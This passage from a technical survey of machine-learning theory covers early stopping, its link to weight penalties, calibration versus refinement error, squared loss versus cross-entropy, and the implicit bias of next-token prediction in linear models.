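Early stopping is much better than fitting every label when the variances fall quickly. If they fall like $1/i^2$, its excess error is of order $n^{-2/3}$, and no method can improve on this rate for all problems of this type. Going from a thousand examples to a million divides this rate by 100 but only halves the lower bound on the excess error of classifiers that fit every label. In simulations with 972 examples, 3,888 dimensions and 10% of the labels reversed, the excess error fell and then rose during training.

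### Choosing when to stop

These guarantees use a stopping time that depends on quantities unknown in practice. Wu and colleagues compare the training loss with that of $w^*$ or a truncated version of it, and Buna and colleagues stop when the weight vector is four times as long as that of the best classifier. The theorems show that a good stopping time exists but give no practical rule for finding it. Buna and colleagues note that rules based only on the data are best understood for regression, where training and testing use the same loss.

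Stopping early has much the same effect as an explicit penalty on the length of the weights. Let $u_\lambda$ minimise $\hat{\mathcal L}(u)+\tfrac\lambda2\|u\|^2$, with $\lambda=1/(\eta t)$. Because the penalised loss curves upwards at least as strongly as the penalty alone,

$$\hat{\mathcal L}(u_\lambda)+\frac{\|u_\lambda\|^2}{2\eta t}+\frac{\|w_t-u_\lambda\|^2}{2\eta t}\ \le\ \hat{\mathcal L}(w_t)+\frac{\|w_t\|^2}{2\eta t}.$$

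Adding the earlier inequality with $u=u_\lambda$ cancels all the losses and leaves $\|w_t-u_\lambda\|\le\|w_t\|/\sqrt2$. At every stopping time, the two solutions are therefore at most 45 degrees apart, and $w_t$ is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as $u_\lambda$.

This holds for any smooth convex loss. For logistic regression on separable data, the distance between the two paths tends to zero if the support vectors with positive dual weights span the same space as the whole training set. Without that condition, the distance can keep growing forever, though extremely slowly, while the paths' directions still converge to the same limit.

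### Shallow networks

Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, proved a similar guarantee for two-layer ReLU networks trained with the logistic loss, where only the hidden weights change during training. The inputs must be bounded, but the labels can depend on them in any way and contain any amount of noise. As the width, the training time and the number of examples grow together, a network trained by early-stopped gradient descent approaches the lowest loss and error rate that any function can achieve, and its predicted probabilities approach the true label probabilities.

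Even with a well-chosen limit on how far the weights may move, the proof requires a network width of order $1/\varepsilon^8$ to guarantee an excess loss of $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 100 million units, ignoring constants. The weights also stay close to their starting values, so the proof does not cover networks that learn substantially new features.

Ji and colleagues also showed why, with a single input variable, a rule that fits every label can fail if it keeps the same prediction between neighbouring points with the same label. If the true label is $+1$ with probability 0.8 everywhere, about 4% of neighbouring pairs both carry the label $-1$. The rule predicts $-1$ between them and is wrong there 80% of the time, while predicting $+1$ would be wrong only 20% of the time. This lowers accuracy by at least 2.4 percentage points, however large the training set is.

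The result covers only one input dimension, where an interval between two mislabelled points can contain a noticeable share of new inputs. In high dimensions, a classifier may be able to fit wrong labels with little effect elsewhere, so the result does not show that neural networks need early stopping.

### Separating calibration from accuracy

Early stopping limits the length of the weights and also affects their direction. Only the length can be corrected easily after training. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split the cross-entropy on new data into two parts:

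$$\text{cross-entropy}=\text{calibration error}+\text{refinement error}.$$

The refinement error is the loss that remains after replacing each predicted probability with the true frequency of the label among examples that received that prediction. It measures how well the outputs distinguish the classes. The calibration error is the amount by which this replacement reduces the loss.

For a linear classifier on two balanced Gaussian classes, the refinement error depends only on the direction of the weights, and for any useful direction, one length removes the calibration error. Temperature scaling can find this length by multiplying all the scores by a single positive number chosen on held-out data, which does not change the predicted labels.

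Berta and colleagues found that the two errors usually reach their minima at different times. When a ResNet-18 learned CIFAR-10, the epoch with the lowest validation loss minimised neither error. They therefore proposed applying temperature scaling after every epoch and keeping the scaled model with the lowest validation loss. On three image data sets, this gave a lower test loss than choosing the epoch first and rescaling afterwards. It also helped on most of the 65 larger tabular data sets, but the results on smaller ones were less clear.

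This is one possible explanation for why the validation loss rose while the error fell in the long CIFAR-10 run of 2017. Temperature scaling can correct the overconfidence caused by growing weights, but it cannot recover the accuracy a linear classifier loses when noisy labels turn its weights in a poor direction.

Either calibration error or refinement error can reach its minimum first. In a theoretical analysis of penalised logistic regression, Berta and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty instead of the training time. As they weakened the penalty, calibration error usually reached its minimum first when most features were equally informative, while refinement error did so when only a few features were informative. Choosing the penalty that minimised refinement error and then rescaling lowered the loss by up to 25%.

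### Training with the squared loss

Good accuracy does not seem to depend on the endless growth of margins under cross-entropy, since a loss with a finite target can do as well. In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, Hui and Belkin (2020) used the squared loss to train networks without a softmax to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. They used the settings published for cross-entropy, apart from the learning rate, and rescaled the loss for some tasks with many classes. Averaged over five runs, the squared loss did at least as well as cross-entropy on 22 of 28 tasks in language, speech and vision.

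| Task and network | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC), BERT | 83.8% correct | 82.1% correct |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% correct | 96.3% correct |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.2% correct | 76.1% correct |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 74.6% correct | 77.0% correct |
| Librispeech, VGG with BLSTM | 9.8% of words wrong | 10.6% of words wrong |

Many differences were small, and some pairs among the 28 tasks were two measurements of the same model. Hui and Belkin stopped training once validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs, so the experiments compare the two losses at ordinary training lengths and do not test the maximum-margin limit. They show that networks can classify well without a loss that keeps pushing the margins towards infinity.

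The squared loss can also lead to the maximum margin. When a linear model can fit all the labels exactly, gradient descent from zero reaches the shortest weight vector that gives every training point a margin of exactly 1. This is also the hard-margin solution whenever every training point is a support vector, as in the 100,000-dimensional example. Hashimoto and colleagues give more general conditions under which the two solutions coincide, and use this to analyse the maximum-margin classifier. In such cases both losses produce the same classifier, so their equal accuracy is not evidence against the margin explanation.

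### Next-token prediction

Language models predict the next token from the preceding text. Their training data are not separable in the usual sense, because the same context can occur with different continuations, which cannot all have probability 1. Pretraining also often makes only about one pass over the data, which leaves little opportunity to fit every token. Berta and colleagues note that models trained this way are often well calibrated, and that fine-tuning, which usually repeats its data, can undo this.

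Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, worked out what replaces the maximum-margin limit in a simplified model. Each distinct context $j$ has a fixed vector $h_j$, and gradient descent on cross-entropy trains only the matrix $W$ that turns this vector into one score per token. The training loss cannot fall below the entropy of the observed continuations. The weights can approach that minimum if two conditions hold:

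1. Some $W$ gives the observed continuations of every context scores that differ by the logarithms of their frequency ratios.
2. Some $W$ gives all the observed continuations of a context equal scores, and scores every other token at least 1 lower.

Under these conditions, and with small enough steps, the weights approach

$$W^*+g\,W^{\text{mm}},$$

where $g$ grows without bound. The finite part $W^*$ reproduces the observed frequencies. The matrix $W^{\text{mm}}$ is the smallest one that meets the second condition, so it maximises a margin between the tokens that follow each context and those that never do.

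Suppose a single context is followed by "doctor" three times and "lawyer" once, and the only other token is "run". The score of "doctor" settles $\ln3\approx1.10$ above that of "lawyer", while the score of "run" keeps falling relative to both. The predicted probabilities approach $\tfrac34$, $\tfrac14$ and 0, and the loss approaches 0.56. The limiting direction $W^{\text{mm}}$ gives "doctor" and "lawyer" equal scores, so only the finite part reflects that "doctor" was three times as common.

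The exponential loss would halve the gap between the logits for "doctor" and "lawyer", as it does with conflicting labels in the two-class case, and a softmax would then give them probabilities of 63% and 37%.

Both conditions hold when the context vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. A large text collection has far more distinct contexts than any practical model's context vectors have dimensions. Thrampoulidis suggests that nonlinear models that also train the context vectors might meet the conditions with fewer dimensions, but the theorem does not cover them. The theorem also describes the limit of repeated training on the same data, which a single pass over the text does not approach.
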